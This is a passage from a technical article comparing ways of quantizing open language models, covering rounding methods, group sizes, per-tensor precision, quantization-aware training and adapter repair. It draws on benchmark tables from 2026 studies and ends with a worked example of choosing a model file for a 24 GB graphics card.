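| LM Studio, 4-bit | 3.39 GB | 0.491 | 37.2% |
| llama.cpp Q4_K_M | 3.41 GB | 0.160 | 50.4% |
| bartowski Q4_K_M | 3.45 GB | 0.127 | 56.0% |
| LookAtMyQuant | 3.39 GB | 0.012 | 59.2% |
| Original | 9.26 GB | 0 | 61.2% |

With 250 problems, the gap between the two Q4_K_M files could be due to chance, but the 22-point gap between the worst and best small files is too large to be.

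Below 4 bits, the rounding method matters more, and the best one depends on the model. In *Right On Q*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) rounded Qwen3 models to 3 bits with GPTQ and with AutoRound, which tunes the rounding by brief optimization. The 1.7-billion-weight model averaged 16.1 on nine benchmarks with GPTQ and 52.0 with AutoRound, compared with 67.6 for the original. The 8-billion-weight model did slightly better with GPTQ, averaging 76.4 compared with 74.3 for AutoRound.

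At 2 bits, methods that round one weight at a time usually fail, while those that replace a group of weights with an entry from a codebook can still work. In *Beyond 4 bits*, Phi-4-mini scored 71.0 on seven question-answering tests at full precision and 61.8 with a 2-bit codebook method. With methods that round one weight at a time, it scored about 29, which is chance level. Codebook formats run only on inference engines that support them. If the only problem is runaway reasoning, the penalty on words such as "Wait" that Lotfi and colleagues tested can be applied without a new model file.

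### Smaller groups or a few precise layers

If switching to another file of the same size does not help, using a little more memory might. In *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested where extra memory helps most. They rounded nine open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights to 4 bits, using a deliberately crude method with a single scale for each matrix row. Then they raised one layer at a time to 8 bits and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned on 22 short tasks.

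The damage was spread across many layers. On average, recovering half of the lost accuracy required restoring 20 percent of the layers, recovering 75 percent required 49 percent, and recovering 90 percent required 73 percent. These figures are optimistic because Hu and Ramachandran restored the layers in order of measured benefit. Qwen3-8B was the exception, where restoring the three best layers recovered essentially all of the lost accuracy.

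No easily computed signal identified the layers to protect. The researchers tried changes in the attention heads that each task relies on, the layers where the model computes its answer, and weight statistics. In Qwen3-8B, the three layers that mattered accounted for only about 7 percent of the total rounding error, so a tool that protected the layers with the largest errors would have missed them.

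They then compared two ways to use the same extra memory, 0.146 bits per weight. The first gives every group of 128 weights its own scale. The second raises some layers from 4 to 8 bits. Since this adds 4 bits per weight in those layers, the extra memory is enough for 0.146 / 4 = 3.65 percent of the layers, or about 1.3 of 36. The table shows the share of the lost accuracy that each option recovered.

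| Model | Smaller groups everywhere | Best layers at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 73% | 52% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67% | 15% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 65% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 41% | 3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 33% | 5% |

Using smaller groups improved scores for all eight models where the comparison was possible. On average, it recovered 9.5 of the 15.1 points lost. Switching from plain rounding to GPTQ or AWQ at the same group size added only about 2 more points.

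Much of this gain comes from the crude baseline. llama.cpp's K-quants already give every 32 weights a scale, so the remedy mostly applies to GPTQ and AWQ files with groups of 128 or more. Going from groups of 128 to groups of 32 with 16-bit scales adds 0.375 bits per weight, or about 1.3 GB for a 27-billion-weight model. The 22 tasks included reading comprehension, but none tested long prompts or easily overlooked details.

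### Protecting particular tensors

Many quantization tools measure each tensor and give more bits to those most sensitive to rounding. Helcig and colleagues, for example, estimate how much the model's output probabilities change when each group of tensors is rounded to each bit-width. A solver then takes milliseconds to pick the best combination for a given model size.

Several sources report gains from such methods. *FAMPWQ* (2026) found that sensitivity to rounding varied by orders of magnitude between layers of one model, and that mixed precision gave lower perplexity than uniform 4-bit rounding at a similar average number of bits. *KronQ* (2026) raised the most sensitive matrices of LLaMA 2 7B from 2 to 3 bits and, at an average of about 2.6 bits, got lower perplexity than competing 3-bit versions. The makers of the quantization tool mlx-optiq report in *gemma 4 support* that Gemma 4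 E4B scored 23.5 percent on GSM8K with uniform 4-bit rounding, and 2.4 times as high at the same 6 GB when a few sensitive layers were kept at 8 bits.

These results can be consistent with widely spread damage, because the damage could be spread across layers but concentrated in certain matrices. *KronQ* upgraded the same kinds of matrix in every layer, whereas Hu and Ramachandran upgraded whole layers. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) found this pattern in 3-bit models. The attention output and feed-forward down matrices had the largest errors in both Qwen and Llama, but the worst layers were 18 to 30 of 36 in Qwen and 7 to 14 of 28 in Llama. The studies also used different measures, with *FAMPWQ* and *KronQ* reporting perplexity and Hu and Ramachandran reporting accuracy.

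There is less agreement about which matrices are most sensitive to quantization. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes K-quants as giving more bits to attention and output tensors and fewer to the feed-forward parts. But *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (Das, Patwari and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which the feed-forward up and down matrices were the most sensitive and the attention matrices much less so.

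In the Gemma 4 E2B file from *LookAtMyQuant*, most of the gain from per-tensor measurement came from the model's lookup tables, which hold 2.35 of its 4.63 billion text weights and tolerate rounding very well. The Q4_K_M rule stores these tables at about 6.6 bits, where they fill 56 percent of the file. Storing them at 4.25 bits freed 0.68 GB for the sensitive matrices. Choosing a bit-width for each matrix separately lowered KL by only 3 to 5 percent. The project's developer, ShinMegamiBoson, advertises 12 times lower KL than Q4_K_M, but a model without such tables would gain much less.

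Sathyanarayanan and Xu tried to repair the use of prompt details directly by strengthening the 30 attention heads that attended most to the answer in models with 4-bit activations. In Qwen3 4B, this raised accuracy at retrieving one of 16 key-value pairs from 42.0 to 54.1 percent, above the unmodified original model's 51.0 percent. The same change raised the original model to 60.9 percent, so it improved retrieval in both versions without closing the gap caused by rounding.

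### Moving up one bit-width

How much an extra bit helps depends on the starting point. Unsloth tested its files of Gemma 3 27B, whose full-precision score is 71.5 percent:

| File | Size | MMLU | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ1_M | 6.5 GB | 48.1% | 0.80 |
| IQ2_XXS | 7.3 GB | 59.2% | 0.52 |
| IQ2_M | 9.0 GB | 66.5% | 0.26 |
| Q2_K_XL | 10.0 GB | 68.7% | 0.22 |
| Q3_K_XL | 12.8 GB | 70.9% | 0.08 |
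| Q4_K_XL | 15.6 GB | 71.5% | 0.02 |

Going from 6.5 to 7.3 GB raised the MMLU score by 11 points, while going from 12.8 to 15.6 GB raised it by less than one. KL still fell by about 70 percent in that last step, so a task that depends on narrow margins could benefit.

### Models trained for low precision

Lei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *E8-QAT*, from Peking University, City University of Hong Kong and Tencent, applied quantization-aware training to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Their method rounds eight weights at a time to the nearest point of a fixed eight-dimensional pattern. All the quantized versions below use 2 bits:

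| Version | Common sense and science | LiveCodeBench (programming) | BFCL (tool calls) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9 | 81.4 | 76.0 | 85.4 |
| Plain rounding | 69.6 | 20.4 | 53.9 | 77.8 |
| Their rounding, before training | 72.3 | 55.7 | 76.1 | 81.9 |
| After training | 73.9 | 80.1 | 74.2 | 83.0 |

Training recovered nearly all of the loss in programming but only about a third of the loss on IFEval, the test closest to a prompt-detail task. The remaining 2.4-point loss on IFEval is within the uncertainty that FriendliAI reported for its own IFEval comparison. Plain rounding lowered the programming score by 61 points and the IFEval score by under 8, which does not suggest that attention to stated requirements fails first. None of these tests requires the model to find a fact hidden in a long text or spot an anomaly.

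The method was less effective on a smaller, dense model. After the same kind of training, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 65.1 on the four common-sense and science tests, compared with 72.5 at full precision.

Training for one format does not make a model robust in others. Unsloth rounded both the ordinary Gemma 3 27B weights and the ones Google had trained for Q4_0. The files made from the ordinary weights scored higher in every format except the smallest. Unsloth's 4-bit file beat Google's Q4_0 file by 71.5 to 70.6 percent. Unsloth says its file is 2 GB smaller, but the difference is about 0.4 GB in matching units. It lists Google's file as 17.2 GB in one table and 16.05 GB in another, apparently because the units changed.

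Google has since applied the training approach selectively. *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes using 2-bit weights for the parts that generate tokens and higher precision for the core reasoning layers.

### Repairing a finished low-bit model

Das and colleagues at AMD rounded the feed-forward gate and up matrices of Qwen3-4B to 2 bits and left everything else at 16. To repair the damage, they added small correction matrices, called adapters, and trained only those to reproduce the original model's probabilities on 10,000 texts it had written.

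| Test | Original | After rounding | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.3 | 24.5 | 60.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 84.9 | 38.4 | 82.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 59.3 | 3.4 | 53.4 |
| TinyGSM8k (school mathematics) | 56.3 | 1.5 | 27.8 |

The repair recovered at least 80 percent of the loss on most of the 12 tests, but only about half on mathematics. Scores recovered well on BoolQ and LAMBADA, which depend on the text of the prompt, but neither test requires the model to notice a small exception. The 12 tests included no needle test.

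Das and colleagues estimate that using 2 bits for these matrices and 4 for the rest would make Qwen3-4B only 7.5 to 20 percent faster than plain 4-bit weights, and they did not test the accuracy of that combination. Zhou and colleagues had also found that this model loses little at 4 bits without any repair.

Repairing a quantized model takes far less memory than full quantization-aware training. For Llama 3.1 8B, *Beyond 4 bits* estimates that adjusting only the codebook takes 18.8 GB, compared with 112.4 GB for full training. On Phi-4-mini, this repair raised the 2-bit score by 2 points, from 61.8 to 63.8, whereas choosing a codebook method raised it by 33 points.

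### A smaller model at higher precision

Maskey's team compared models at equal memory, but all of them were trained from scratch. For models that are already trained, Zheng and colleagues give the most useful figures. Their method, OnQ, trains the quantized model on answers it writes itself, with the original model supplying the target probabilities for each token. The sizes below are the number of weights times the bits per weight, and exclude scales and any matrices left unrounded.

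| Qwen3 version | Approximate size | Average of nine tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, 16 bits | 16 GB | 81.8 | 84.8 |
| 8 billion, 3 bits | 3 GB | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| 8 billion, 2 bits | 2 GB | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| 4 billion, 16 bits | 8 GB | 79.9 | 83.4 |
| 4 billion, 3 bits | 1.5 GB | 76.3 | 81.5 |
| 1.7 billion, 16 bits | 3.4 GB | 67.6 | 71.1 |

The 4-billion-weight model at 3 bits beat the 8-billion-weight model at 2 bits while taking less memory. Without the extra training the gap was wide, at 72.7 against 2.9 with GPTQ. Above 2 bits the larger model does better, and at 3 bits it nearly matched the 4-billion-weight model at 16 bits in well under half the space. For these models, the best choice is therefore the largest one that fits at 3 bits or more, and a smaller model is better only when the larger one would have to run at 2 bits.

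### A worked choice for a 24 GB card

Suppose someone with a 24 GB graphics card wants to use Qwen3.8 27B to check bundles of logs and settings files for exceptions. Each bundle is 50,000 tokens long, and the model may write 15,000 tokens of reasoning. If the engine and the display take 1.5 GB, 22.5 GB remain for the weights and the KV cache. At 16 bits, the cache needs about 2.3 GB per 32,000 tokens. An 8-bit cache takes half as much, according to localbench's *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache*.

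| File | Size | Context with a 16-bit cache | Context with an 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 (4-bit) | 20.6 GB | 26,000 tokens | 53,000 tokens |
| bartowski Q4_K_M | 17.8 GB | 65,000 | 130,000 |
| AD-IQ3_S | 13.8 GB | 120,000 | 240,000 |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 9.8 GB | 175,000 | 350,000 |

The 29 GB Q8_0 file does not fit, and the NVFP4 file leaves too little memory for the work. Q4_K_M with a 16-bit cache just fits, so it is the first candidate. A 14-billion-weight model at 8.5 bits would take 15 GB, which is little less than Q4_K_M takes, and it would be a weaker model to begin with.

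*shoehorn*, a program by notactuallytreyanastasio, chooses a format for each tensor until the model fills the available memory, but filling the card exactly is not a goal in itself. The program's example fits Qwen3-4B into 519 MiB, about 1.1 bits per weight.

The first test can take little compute. The Kaitchup, a newsletter on running models at low cost, starts with MATH-500 because good models score near the top, so a clear drop is an early warning. It then uses MMLU-Pro to check for lost knowledge. A poor score on either could rule out a quantized file, but neither test measures whether the model will pick up on an odd line in a log.

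Comparing Q4_K_M with the original model requires the minimal pairs and matched ordinary prompts described earlier, with the original running on a rented machine. The user could write 400 pairs at 8,000 tokens and 400 at 50,000, enough to detect a loss of about 5 points at each length. If Q4_K_M loses less than the user's chosen limit at both lengths, the user can keep it. If the loss is too large only at 50,000 tokens, splitting the bundles into shorter prompts is free and worth trying before switching models.

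The choice is harder if the bundles grow to 100,000 tokens. The user can then keep Q4_K_M and store the cache at 8 bits, or keep the cache at 16 bits and switch to AD-IQ3_S. When localbench changed only the cache precision, it found that Gemma 4 was sensitive to the change and Qwen 3.6 was not, which favors the 8-bit cache for a Qwen model. However, localbench measured KL divergence on an earlier version, so the user should run the same pairs at 100,000 tokens with both options. If quality drops too much with both, a second graphics card or a hosted copy at higher precision is better than UD-Q2_K_XL, which had already performed worse in Migdał's agent tests.
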